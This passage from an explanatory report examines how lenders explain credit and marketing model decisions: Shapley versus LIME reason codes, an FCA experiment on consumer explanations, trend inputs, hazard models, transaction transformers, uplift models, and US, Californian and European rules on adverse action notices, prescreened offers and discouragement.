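Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the look-alike test, they found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four inputs and checked whether the model would accept that person. If so, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In the change test, they moved the four inputs in a favourable direction, within the range of the data, and checked whether the applicant then passed. The table gives average results.

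| How the tool chose the four inputs | Look-alikes accepted, complex models | Refusals reversed, complex models | Look-alikes accepted, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For the complex models, LIME was barely better than choosing inputs at random. It did much better on the logistic regression, as expected of a method that fits linear models. Implementation also mattered. Two tools ranked Shapley values by size and ignored whether each input raised or lowered the risk, so they could list an applicant's strength as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24 percent of look-alikes.

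Changing the inputs identified by the better Shapley tools still reversed few refusals. Blattner and Spiess suggest that four inputs out of hundreds can't move the estimate much, and that some applicants were far from the cutoff. Both explanations are plausible, and both mean that a faithful list of four reasons may be of little practical use to the applicant.

The tools also differed in which inputs they named. For the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive Shapley values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Two LIME tools shared an average of 0.3 for the complex models. When the researchers grouped inputs into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, agreement for the complex models rose to 2.3 for the Shapley tools and 1.5 for the LIME tools. Some of that increase is due to chance, because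 two tools are more likely to match when there are fewer categories.

In a separate task, companies had to find each applicant a path to approval within a year. For the XGBoost model, the most successful tool reversed 98 percent of refusals but averaged 235 changes per applicant. The least successful reversed 7 percent with four changes each. For the logistic regression, one tool reversed every refusal with four changes each, but more than half of its changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year. For about a third of applicants, a company's path to approval shared no inputs with its own list of reasons.

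These results support Shapley values over LIME as a starting point for adverse action notices on complex models, provided the lender counts only contributions that raised the risk. The companies never turned inputs into the wording that applicants read, because the credit bureau had masked some input descriptions, so the results do not show that the finished notices would be accurate.

### What consumers do with an explanation

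The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether explanations help people spot bad decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five invented credit applications, with the applicant's profile, the algorithm's decision and an explanation. Participants knew the algorithm could be wrong, and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging its decisions.

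The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. One group saw a data overview, which listed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. Another saw a factor list, which showed only the inputs the algorithm had used and the importance and direction of each one's effect. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw both plus the exact decision rule.

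Two of the five decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm counted a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 and low card use solely because of a debt-collection account. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the data overview, and how many percentage points higher or lower the figure was with each of the others.

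| Measure | Data overview | Factor list | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but performed worse overall. The factor list and the combination made them slightly better at spotting wrong data but much less likely to question bad logic. Adding the rule to the combination lowered the share who challenged the reliance on one factor from 71 to 59 percent.

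Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. The effect of adding the rule fits this explanation, but the experiment was not designed to test it. They also suggest that wrong data may be easier to notice when there are fewer figures to read. In an earlier experiment they cite, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that extra information made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes.

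The experiment is a limited guide to real refusals. Participants judged strangers' applications and had the correct data, whereas a real applicant may have to remember whether a payment was late. Every group received an explanation, so the results compare types of explanation but do not show whether any is better than none. The researchers used their own prediction of who would fall behind to decide that the two logic errors were errors, and a cautious lender might defend refusing someone over a recent debt-collection account.

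The findings still complicate the case for showing applicants the exact rule. The letter sketched earlier for our European applicant lists the four inputs, their direction and the cutoff, so it resembles the combination plus rule. Given these results, it may be no better than a plain overview of the data at helping the applicant notice a wrongly recorded missed payment, and worse at prompting them to object that the model ignores income. The lender could add a sentence saying that the model ignores income, although the experiment did not test this. The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes, so a British lender could compare versions of its refusal letter in the same way.

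## Models that use a customer's history over time

The example formula uses card utilisation on the day of the application, so it doesn't distinguish a customer who is steadily borrowing more from one who is paying down debt. Suppose two customers are both using 60 percent of their limits that day, but six months earlier one was using 20 percent and the other 90. If each has two years of credit history, two recent inquiries and no missed payments, the formula gives both log-odds of −3.24, or a 3.8 percent chance of default.

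The lender could add a term equal to 0.03 times the change in utilisation over the six months, measured in percentage points. In practice it would also re-estimate the other weights, but the example leaves them unchanged.

| | Rose from 20 to 60 percent | Fell from 90 to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without the trend | −3.24 | −3.24 |
| Trend term | +1.20 | −0.90 |
| Log-odds with the trend | −2.04 | −4.14 |
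| Probability of default | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Decision at the 10 percent cutoff | Refuse | Approve |

The log-odds now differ by 2.1, so the first customer's odds of default are about eight times as high. The lender can also give a reason that is easy to understand: "your card use rose from 20 to 60 percent of your limits in six months".

A temporal model has inputs or outputs that are ordered in time. Some estimate when a borrower will default, and others take thousands of raw transactions as input.

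### Trend and recency inputs

Credit bureaus sell trended data, which records a person's balances, limits and payments month by month. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes how bureau products condense 24 months of these records into columns such as average utilisation, the number of months over the limit and the change in balance. A lender can use such a column in a scorecard like any other input, and can put its name and time window directly into a notice.

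The way a lender calculates change over the window can decide the case. The first customer may have climbed steadily from 20 to 60 percent, or may have stayed at 20 percent for five months and jumped to 60 in the sixth. Subtracting the first figure from the last gives 40 points either way. Fitting a straight line through the seven monthly figures also gives 40 points for the steady climb, but only 25.7 for the jump. If the customer's figure jumped, using the fitted line would lower the estimate from 11.5 to 7.8 percent, and the lender would approve.

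Changes in card limits affect the trend in utilisation as well as its level. If an issuer cut a customer's limit to a third, utilisation would rise from 20 to 60 percent and the trend term would add 1.2 to the log-odds without any new borrowing. Scoring the change in balance instead would avoid this.

Calendar effects can look like trends too. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports that borrowers' median account balance jumps on the last banking day of the month, when salaries arrive, and drops on the next, when fixed payments go out. The median balance also falls more in January than in any other month. A lender that compared a December balance with a January one would therefore often find a decline that had little to do with the customer. Comparing the same month in two years removes most of this seasonal effect.

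Fixed windows also create sudden changes. The example model counts missed payments in the past year, so the applicant it refused at 17.7 percent would drop below 9 percent and pass on the day the missed payment turned a year old, without having done anything. With a recency input, such as months since the last missed payment, the effect can fade gradually.

### One model, two sets of reasons

The change in utilisation is today's figure minus the earlier one, so the formula has an equivalent form:

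0.02 × now + 0.03 × (now − six months ago) = 0.05 × now − 0.03 × six months ago

In the second form, high utilisation six months ago counts in the applicant's favour. A validator would probably object to the weights 0.05 and −0.03, which appeared earlier as an example of self-cancelling effects between two correlated inputs. The same validator might accept the trend term, although the two formulas give every applicant the same score.

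The two forms give different reasons for the same score. Suppose the average applicant used 30 percent of their credit limit at both dates. The customer whose card use rose is then 1.8 log-odds above average on utilisation. In the first form, 1.2 of that comes from the increase and 0.6 from the current level. In the second, 1.5 comes from the current level and 0.3 from having used too little credit six months ago, which would make no sense as a reason in a refusal letter. How readable a temporal model is therefore depends partly on which inputs its builders chose.

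The second form also explains why some modellers reject trend inputs. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* requires that more exposure must not lower the estimated risk. Utilisation slopes and balance changes break this rule, so the paper uses only averages and counts over fixed windows.

Of the two customers, the one who is paying down debt had higher utilisation in every earlier month. Any model that never lets higher past utilisation lower the risk estimate must therefore rate that customer at least as risky as the one whose debt is growing. If the lender replaced the trend term with average utilisation over the six months, the improving customer would average about 75 percent and the other about 40 percent, so the improving customer would be rated riskier. Lenders have to choose between guaranteeing that higher utilisation in any single month never lowers the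 risk estimate and being able to reward improvement.

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* also treats monotonicity as a requirement of US supervisory guidance on model risk. That seems too strong, at least as a general rule against using trends, because the US mortgage market is now adopting scores that use them.

### FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from US lenders, accepted only the Classic FICO score for decades. Two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, use trended data. The companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), validated both in October 2022, but only one is in use so far.

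According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, a limited group of lenders could deliver loans with VantageScore 4.0 from April 2026, and all approved lenders could do so from 9 September. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software that month included a VantageScore 4.0. Some of those applications will never become loans.

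Lenders cannot yet deliver loans with FICO 10T. FHFA aims for pilot lenders to deliver the first ones in December 2027, followed by a limited rollout in April 2028 and broad eligibility in September 2028, according to Liezel Once's *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (2026). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both scores sooner, for case numbers it assigns from 1 January 2027. Lenders have shown considerable interest, as Finkelstein reported in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* (2026). Classic FICO remains acceptable and has no retirement date.

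FICO, which sells the 10T score, says lenders could use it to approve 5 percent more mortgages at no extra risk. Outsiders can now test this claim because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published 10T scores in July 2026 for loans they acquired between April 2013 and September 2025. The data start in 2013 because the three national credit bureaus did not all reliably provide trended data before then.

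The choice of score can matter a great deal to individual borrowers. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Once's publication about borrowers who scored, for example, 642 on FICO and 708 on VantageScore. A loan originator said that people with long credit records, like herself, tend to score lower on VantageScore 4.0. These are anecdotes, and trended data may not be the cause, since the newer scores also consider rent payments.

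### Hazard models

Most scores give one probability for a fixed period. A discrete-time hazard model estimates the risk for each month separately. The hazard is the probability that a borrower defaults in a given month if they have not defaulted before it. Botha and Verster (2025), in *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9*, a tutorial for banks, use a logistic regression to estimate it:

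log(hₜ ÷ (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

Here hₜ is the hazard in month t, the x terms are inputs such as utilisation, and αₜ is a constant for each month, or group of months, since the loan began. A borrower who gets through a period without defaulting has avoided default in every month of it, so the monthly chances of no default multiply. With hazards of 1, 2 and 3 percent in the first three months, the chance of no default is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941, and the chance of default within three months is 5.9 percent. Adding the hazards would give 6 percent, which is slightly too high because someone who defaults in the first month cannot default again in the second.

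To fit the model, the lender turns each loan into one row per month. A loan that defaults in its fourth month becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, and one still in good standing after three months becomes 0, 0, 0. The model can therefore learn from loans that have not finished. Suppose 40 of 100 borrowers repay early in the first month and three of the rest default in the second. The second month's hazard is 3 out of 60, or 5 percent, because the 40 could no longer default. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) handles early repayment this way. It also bases each month's hazard only on information up to the previous month, so later events cannot leak into the estimate.

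Botha and Verster applied the method to 90,000 South African mortgages from 2007 to 2022. Default risk was high soon after a loan began, then fell, and rose again late in the loan's life. They suggest that new owners struggle with their first payments, and that the late rise partly reflects older loans that defaulted soon after the 2008 financial crisis. A validator can read this pattern directly from the α terms and ask whether the crisis should influence predictions for new loans.

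The method is also popular in accounting. The international standard IFRS 9 requires banks to estimate a loan's expected losses over its remaining life if its credit risk has risen significantly.

Hazard models are harder to use at the application stage, because the lender does not know the borrower's future utilisation. Botha and Verster describe a solution by Breeden and Crook, who fitted 13 submodels to US mortgage data, one for each lag of a delinquency variable, to avoid forecasting some of the inputs. This approach had a lower forecast error than the alternatives they tried. Botha and Verster worry that maintaining so many models makes mistakes more likely.

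The reasons for a refusal are still easy to calculate, because each month's log-odds is a sum and the lender can compare every term with a baseline. If the weights and inputs stay constant, the ranking of reasons is the same in every month. Some researchers let the weights change over the life of the loan, and Botha and Verster report that this generally improves predictions. Recent inquiries might then be the main reason in month two and utilisation in month twenty, so the lender would have to decide which period the notice describes.

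Additive models extend the same idea with curves. *Simultaneous Estimation and Model Choice for Big Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (2025) sets out a hazard model with one curve for elapsed time and one for each input. A lender could also fit separate curves for current utilisation and for utilisation three and six months ago. Doing this for 24 months of four inputs would take 96 curves, and the reasons would be as unstable as with the near-duplicate utilisation inputs discussed earlier. Adding up all the curves for one input would make the reason more stable, but it would no longer show which months the reason came from.

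### Networks that read raw transactions

A trend input captures only what its designer thought of measuring. Sequence models instead read raw events, such as card payments, in order.

A recurrent network processes a customer's transactions one at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each transaction. It then uses the final state to estimate the risk of default. Because each update partly overwrites the state, the network tends to lose information about early transactions. A transformer processes all the transactions together. For each one, it calculates attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1, and combines information from the other transactions in those proportions. It repeats this over many layers.

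*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a transformer that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions. It splits each transaction into short codes, or tokens. One token shows whether money came in or went out, one places the amount in one of 21 ranges, three give the date, and several encode the text description. A transaction takes about 14 tokens, so the 2,048-token limit covers roughly 150 transactions.

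The team first trained the network to predict the next token in customers' histories, which requires no information about defaults. It then trained the network together with a second one, which handles 291 conventional inputs such as bureau scores, to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The larger version has about 330 million parameters. None of them is the weight for a specific pattern such as "card use rose", even if the network has learned to detect that pattern.

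Other firms have built similar systems. *CADENCE* (2026), which forecasts businesses' transactions for lending decisions, lists examples at Visa and Featurespace.

### Whether attention weights explain a decision

Some sequence models are designed to be interpretable. RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2016 to predict illness from patients' medical visits, uses two recurrent networks only to set weights, one for each visit and the other for the details within it. The prediction is a weighted sum of the visit data, so a user can divide the log-odds exactly among visits and details. A lender could use monthly statements in place of visits.

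The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Lim and colleagues proposed in 2019, forecasts quantities such as electricity demand. It calculates a weight for each input, and its attention layer is modified so that users can average the attention weights into one pattern over past periods. Users can see which inputs and periods the model tends to rely on, but the weights do not divide an individual prediction into contributions that add up to it.

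RETAIN comes closer to what a refusal notice requires. It divides the score exactly among the months, but a month's contribution may not match how much the score would change if that month's record were corrected. Suppose a late payment in March has a risk value of 2.0 and a weight of 0.7, and April has a value of 1.0 and a weight of 0.3. March contributes 1.4 log-odds and April 0.3. Then the credit bureau finds that the late payment was an error. March's value falls to 0.2, but the networks also recalculate the weights, perhaps to 0.2 and 0.8. The total falls by only 0.86, from 1.70 to 0.84, although the late payment had seemed to account for most of March's 1.4.

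Ordinary attention weights are more controversial as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights in recurrent language models with an attention layer often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the weights for one prediction at a time does not show that a trained model could have arrived at them. They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different weights, and found those weights less informative than the originals when reused in a simpler network. They also found that attention did no better than equal weights on some tasks.

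Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is reasonable if a plausible account is enough, but a US lender has to describe the factors it actually scored. Attention weights can fail that stricter test in two ways. First, if a customer used 90 percent of their limits in both March and April, and the network represents the two months identically, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9, so the month named in a notice would be arbitrary. Second, attention weights have no sign, so the event with the largest weight might be a salary payment that lowered the estimated risk.

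Katariya, Varma and colleagues (2025) at the US bank Capital One tested attention on real financial data in *FinTRec*, using a transformer that ranks marketing and service content for customers. They scored each customer visit using attention weights and a related method that also uses gradients, then trained a model on only the top-ranked visits. AUC was 4 percent below the full model's with only the most important visit, 5 percent below with only the second most important, and 2 percent below with both.

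Katariya and colleagues take this as support for their ranking. But they did not compare the top visits with visits chosen at random, and the second visit did almost as well as the first, so perhaps many other visits would have done well too. The test also measures how much information a visit contains, while an explanation has to show how the original model used that information. They say they have yet to compare their method with Shapley-based ones on this data.

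### Results at Nubank, Revolut and Capital One

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of transformers trained at the financial company Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The table compares the largest Revolut model, Capital One's FinTRec and nuFormer with each company's own earlier model. All changes are relative, so a 10 percent gain would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77.

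| Company | What the model predicts | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nubank | Late payment, main market | AUC | +1.25% |
| Nubank | Lending risk, main market | AUC | +2.23% |
| Revolut | Default within 12 months | AUC | +12.4% |
| Revolut | Whether someone who abandoned a credit application will open a message | AUC | +20.4% |
| Revolut | Whether a customer will be profitable | AUC | +2.6% |
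| Revolut | Which message works best for whom (an uplift model) | Area under the uplift curve | +163.7% |
| Revolut | Money laundering | F0.5, which favours precision | −47.1% |
| Capital One | Whether a customer takes up a marketing offer | Log loss (lower is better) | −55% |

Nubank's gain may be the best evidence here, though it looks small, because it was measured against a boosted-tree model trained on 203 million rows and lasted through a further six months of data. Nubank now uses nuFormer for every customer in one market with over 100 million users. After the launch, a proxy the bank uses for long-term results improved by 32 percent, about three times the usual gain from a model upgrade.

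A smaller Nubank experiment tested the two halves of the model separately and together. The transformer alone had an AUC about 1.9 percent below that of the conventional, hand-built inputs alone, and combining the two gave an AUC about 1 percent above that of the hand-built inputs. At least in credit, most of the predictive power therefore still comes from the hand-built inputs.

Revolut's gains are harder to interpret because the company does not publish absolute figures. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a 12.4 percent gain means the old model scored at most 0.89, but it could have been much weaker. The tests were also run on past data. PRAGMA failed on money laundering because it processes each customer's history in isolation, while the old model used links between customers.

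Capital One's experiment gives the clearest evidence that long histories help in marketing. With only one past interaction, the transformer's log loss was 0.1135, worse than the 0.0984 of the company's random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The transformer's loss fell to 0.0844 with five interactions, 0.0478 with 50, and 0.0439 with 120. Katariya and colleagues estimate from simulations that the value of the resulting sales could rise by up to 41.5 percent, but the live result was still pending. Simulations of an earlier upgrade had suggested a gain of up to 37.5 percent, and the live test showed 10 percent.

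### Do the rules favour readable temporal models?

Katariya and colleagues write that financial firms still rely on tree-based models mainly because of regulation, such as the duty to explain loan denials. But a model with hundreds of trees is not readable either. If regulation explains the preference, it favours models that lenders already have tools to explain, and lenders could gain such tools for sequence models too.

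None of the US, European or British rules described so far mentions temporal models. Any legal preference for readable ones has to come from the general duties, some of which support it more strongly than others.

Readable models make it easier to give applicants reasons tied to events. With a trend input, the lender can write that card use rose from 20 to 60 percent between April and October, which the applicant can check against old statements. US law requires a specific and accurate factor, but not the dates. For a transformer that reads 150 transactions, the lender would have to approximate Shapley values for events or groups of events, because the transactions have 2¹⁵⁰ possible combinations. It would then have to describe the result in words, such as "frequent cash withdrawals in the week before payday", and confirm that they match what the network detected.

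**Reproducing the decision as of its date.** An auditor who reruns a model needs the data as they stood when the lender decided. Even a readable formula may give the wrong answer on today's data, because banks alter transaction records as payments clear or customers reverse them, and bureaus correct their files. Nubank presents each transaction as it existed on the scoring date and compares current records with old snapshots. This exposed a fault in which early repayments of buy-now-pay-later purchases changed the dates of past transactions, which leaked future information into the training data. The readable model's advantage is that the lender has to keep only five or six numbers per applicant instead of the full transaction history.

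If a bureau deletes a mistaken late payment, the log-odds from the example formula fall by exactly 0.8 for any applicant, and a clerk can check the new result by hand. A lender can rerun a transformer just as quickly, but its estimate is not guaranteed to fall when a late payment is removed.

Trend inputs weaken this advantage. If the customer who seemed to have dropped from 90 percent had really been at 60 all along, correcting the record would raise the estimate from 1.6 to 3.8 percent, leaving the customer worse off for having reported the error. The lender can at least see this in the formula beforehand and decide whether to accept it.

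**Monitoring for drift.** A lender has to notice when customers or data have changed so much that the model no longer fits. With a scorecard, it can watch a handful of inputs and calculate how many points each shift adds to or takes from a score. Nubank monitors every field that enters nuFormer, including the wording of transaction descriptions, along with totals such as daily transactions per user. This takes more work, and the effect of a wording change on the score is harder to estimate. But the stable results over six months suggest that this monitoring is manageable.

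The main evidence against a strict compliance argument is that firms already run sequence models. Affirm, the US checkout lender, scores customers with a transformer and, like other lenders, must give specific reasons when it refuses credit. Nubank does not name the market where nuFormer makes credit decisions, but it has that many customers only in Brazil, where US and EU law do not apply. Revolut lends in Europe, but the results in *PRAGMA* are from offline tests.

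These cases show that some lenders consider the risk acceptable, but not that the reasons those lenders give are accurate. Neither Braithwaite and colleagues nor Ostroukhov and colleagues describe how a refused customer would learn what in their transactions had counted against them. Another team at Nubank may handle that question, but a US lender that copied the design would need an answer before it refused anyone.

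Such a lender could also look for the patterns that the transformer has learned, turn them into named inputs such as "cash withdrawals in the week before payday", and add these to a readable model. If the new inputs recovered most of a gain like Nubank's 1.25 percent, the lender would have little reason to put the transformer itself into production.

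## Marketing decisions and how far the duties reach them

Lenders usually decide whom to tell about a loan before anyone applies. They make that choice with models much like the ones described so far, and some of the largest gains in Revolut's and Capital One's tests came from marketing. But most duties to explain begin with an application, so people whom a marketing model excludes rarely find out.

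### What marketing models predict

Besides response models, marketing departments use churn models, which estimate who is about to leave, and customer-value models, which estimate the profit a customer will bring over the relationship. If a cardholder brings in $100 in profit a year and has an 80 percent chance of staying each year, the expected total is $100 + $80 + $64 and so on, or $500. With a 90 percent chance of staying, it would be $1,000.

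High-value customers aren't always low-risk. Someone who carries a large card balance pays a lot of interest, while someone who clears the card every month pays none. A value model may therefore rank a heavy borrower near the top, even though a default model rates the same person as risky.

An uplift model predicts only the change an offer makes. Suppose a company can send an offer to 1,000 customers like A or 1,000 like B. Each offer costs $2 to send, and each sale earns $50.

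| | Customers like A | Customers like B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying with the offer | 30% | 12% |
| Chance of buying without it | 28% | 2% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 10 points |
| Buyers per 1,000 offers | 300 | 120 |
| Buyers the offer added | 20 | 100 |
| Profit, counting every buyer | $13,000 | $4,000 |
| Profit, counting only added buyers | −$1,000 | $3,000 |

A response model picks group A and an uplift model picks group B. A campaign report that counts every buyer would make the response model look better, although 280 of group A's 300 buyers would have bought without the campaign.

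Marketers call customers like B persuadables. Sure things buy with or without the offer, lost causes never buy, and sleeping dogs react badly to contact, for example by closing a card they had forgotten about. In lending, a persuadable is someone who would not have taken the loan without the offer. Uplift in sales does not measure whether that person can repay, so the lender still needs a default model.

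### Why uplift is hard to check and explain

A company cannot observe the same customer both with and without an offer, so if a customer like B buys after receiving one, the company cannot tell whether the offer made the difference. Credit models have a milder form of this problem. A lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, but it does learn whether each accepted borrower repaid.

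Companies therefore estimate uplift by withholding the offer from a random group. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) notes that uplift methods are typically designed for data from such experiments. One common method fits a model to the customers who got the offer, fits another to those who didn't, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Another method fits a single model with the offer as an input and runs it for each customer once with the offer and once without.

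Random variation can easily hide small differences. With 1,000 customers like A in each group, the estimated uplift of 2 points would have a standard error of about 2 points, too large to distinguish the uplift from zero. For B, the estimated uplift of 10 points would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

Analysts test a whole model with a Qini curve, ranking customers by predicted uplift and plotting the number of added buyers as the company contacts more of the list. With 1,000 customers of each type, contacting everyone adds 120 buyers. Contacting the first half of the uplift model's list adds 100, compared with 20 for the response model's list and 60 for a random half. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of home blood-pressure monitoring, explains that the curve rises through the persuadables, stays flat for sure things and lost causes, and falls where contact does harm.

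A model can do well on this test and still reveal little about individuals. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) compared four methods on 14 million customer records from an advertising experiment. The 20 percent of customers ranked highest by the best model accounted for 77.7 percent of the extra website visits. But another method gave a margin of error for each customer, and the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for 98 percent of them. That method used only a tenth of the data, so more data might have narrowed the margins.

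The Qini score can rank models wrongly when the outcome is an amount of money. *UpliftBench* (2026) constructs an example with 12 customers in which one large purchase gives a nearly random model a higher score than a nearly correct one. Deleting that purchase reverses the ranking. A few very large loans would cause the same problem for a lender that measured uplift in dollars borrowed.

Reasons are also harder to state. Suppose an offer adds 1.0 to everyone's log-odds of buying. It raises one customer's chance of buying from 28 to 51 percent and another's from 2 to 5 percent. The offer has the same coefficient for both, but the uplift is 23 percentage points for the first and 3 for the second. Every input that affects ordinary buying therefore also affects uplift, even if it has nothing to do with how people react to offers. Singh calculated Shapley values to find which inputs drove the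 differences, but for a different model from the one that ranked customers best. A company that did the same would be explaining a model it did not use to choose customers.

### No application, no refusal notice

A person whom a US lender leaves off a mailing list has applied for nothing, so neither of the federal refusal notices applies.

The marketing exclusion in Colorado's act on automated decisions also covers advertising, search and "differentiated product recommendations". The act also excludes routine business processes, but only if they don't materially influence eligibility, price or access. The marketing exclusion has no such condition, so it seems to apply even when a campaign determines who hears about a cheap loan.

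The boundary is less clear for offers with personalised terms. The act covers decisions about prices or terms that are likely to limit a person's access to lending, and its section on notices mentions decisions about "offering" credit. A mailed offer at an unusually high rate could be marketing, a decision on terms, or both. The act doesn't specify which classification takes priority, although an exclusion would normally override the general definition.

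California has a matching but shorter exclusion. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency explains that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer". The agency had also proposed to regulate profiling for behavioural advertising, but dropped the idea to make the rules simpler for businesses "at this time". It may return to the definition later. The exclusion does not mention product recommendations, but the agency also removed "access to" services from the definition, so a recommendation alone would probably not count as a significant decision. Californians keep other rights over advertising data, as the title of AdExchanger's *Behavioral Ads Get a Break But Not a Free Pass* suggests. For example, they can tell a business not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising.

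### Prescreened offers

US law regulates marketing most closely when a lender uses credit-bureau data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the lender buy a prescreened list without people's permission, but the lender must honour its firm offer of credit to anyone who still meets the criteria used to build the list. It can also apply further creditworthiness tests and require collateral, but only if it set these conditions before selecting people.

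Suppose the lender in the worked example mails everyone whose estimated probability of default is below 10 percent. When it buys the list, our applicant has no missed payments and uses 60 percent of their limits, so the estimate is 5.0 percent and the lender sends the offer. By the time they reply, they have missed a payment and are using 90 percent of their limits. The estimate is now 17.7 percent, and the lender may refuse. If it does, it owes an adverse action notice, because the reply was an application. If the applicant had missed the payment a month earlier, the lender would not have sent the offer and would have owed no explanation.

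Each offer must state that the lender used information from the person's credit file and that the person met its criteria. It must also explain how to opt out of future lists. People can opt out for five years online or by phone, or permanently by signing a form. Since March 2026, federal law has also stopped bureaus from selling most "trigger leads", which tell lenders that someone has just applied for a mortgage elsewhere. Exceptions include cases where the person consented or the lender already has certain relationships with the borrower.

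The lender must keep its selection criteria on file for three years. Regulation B separately requires it to keep the text of the offer, the criteria and any complaints for 25 months. If the lender mailed only people with a predicted uplift above 3 points, that cutoff would be one of the criteria. An examiner could ask for it, but the people below it would have no right to know about it.

### The narrower ban on discouragement

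Regulation B also restricts what lenders say to people who have not applied yet. Until 2026, it banned any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis such as race, sex or age, from applying. The official commentary extended the ban to "acts or practices", and federal agencies relied on that commentary in cases against lenders that avoided Black neighbourhoods.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July, narrows the ban in three ways. Only words and images count as statements, so a lender's choice of where to advertise does not. The ban covers only statements directed at applicants or prospective applicants. It applies only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

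The CFPB adds that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage people who were not the intended recipients, which is important for targeted advertising. The agency's example of discouragement is a sign reading "Credit available only to applicants under age 65". If the lender instead runs a friendly advert and sets the platform to show it only to people under 65, it has made no discouraging statement to anyone, and the older people it excluded never see the advert.

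Consumer groups warned the CFPB that this would permit digital redlining, the online equivalent of avoiding certain neighbourhoods. Some imagined a lender displaying a sign that welcomed only white applicants, then claiming that nobody else was an intended recipient. Such a sign would probably still break the rule, because the commentary prohibits statements to the general public that express a discriminatory preference. The concern is stronger online, where the lender can choose the audience and the public never sees the advert.

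Lenders replied that deciding where to advertise is ordinary business and that the old standard exposed them to lawsuits over those decisions. The CFPB also argued that the standard discouraged lawful speech. The new text gives lenders a clearer test, but it does so by leaving out who receives a message, which is the part of the process that marketing models control.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including through a proxy that a lender chose for that purpose. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) points out that the statute refers only to "applicants", and that "prospective applicants" comes from the regulation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the statute prohibits discouraging prospective applicants, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate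 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). That case concerned remarks on a lender's radio programme, so it does not settle whether simply not marketing to a group counts as discouragement.

Fair-lending groups and two firms that test lending models sued over the rule in May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another lawsuit in October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

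### European rules on marketing and personalised offers

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop, and it cannot weigh the objection against its own interests, as it can with some other uses of data. It must tell people about this right no later than its first message to them. The UK has kept the same right. An objection to marketing doesn't stop a lender from using the data to assess a loan application.

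The right to learn a model's logic is less certain in marketing, because it depends on a decision having legal or similarly significant effects. European data-protection authorities said in guidelines on automated decisions that targeted advertising usually has no such effect. They allowed for exceptions, such as when someone in financial difficulty repeatedly sees adverts for high-interest loans. An uplift model could unintentionally select such people if they respond most strongly to the offers.

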